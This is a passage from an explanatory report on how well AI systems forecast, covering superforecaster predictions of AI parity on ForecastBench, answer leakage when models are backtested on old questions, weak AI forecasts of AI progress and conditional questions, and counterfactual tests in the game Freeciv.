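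People had also forecast when parity would arrive. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) describes a survey, published by the panel's organisers in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. A straight-line extrapolation from October 2025 had given November 2026. Parity is a slightly lower bar than beating the baseline, but the trend line was still much closer than any of the three groups, whose dates were all too late.

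#### Long and unprecedented questions

All the questions in the Metaculus contests resolve within months, and most of the resolved questions on ForecastBench also had short lead times. The first of these contests took place in 2024, so no program has a scored live forecast made five years in advance.

Testing programs on old questions doesn't solve this, because a model asked in 2026 for a forecast from 2016 may have read the answer during training or may find it through a search. Telling the model to ignore the answer doesn't help. One experiment in the review of Metaculus's work found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to do this and models that had no knowledge of the answer. Such tests work only with a model whose training data ends before the question opens, and no capable model's training data ends that early.

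AI programs, like people, seem to forecast AI progress poorly. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. If the Navier–Stokes result counts, that forecast earns a Brier score of 0.90. Some experts told Alexander that forecasting AI poses no special problem, and one bad miss can't settle the matter. But programs that learn from human writing and search human commentary may well be overcautious because their sources are.

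Timeline estimates also depend on conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. In November 2026, experts there still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at these questions, and were preparing a better test.

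Governments would most like to know how much a policy such as a pause would change the date. That question is even harder, because history runs only once and nobody can check the answer. As a substitute, the institute is trying the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. This can show whether a program distinguishes cause from coincidence in a game with fixed rules.
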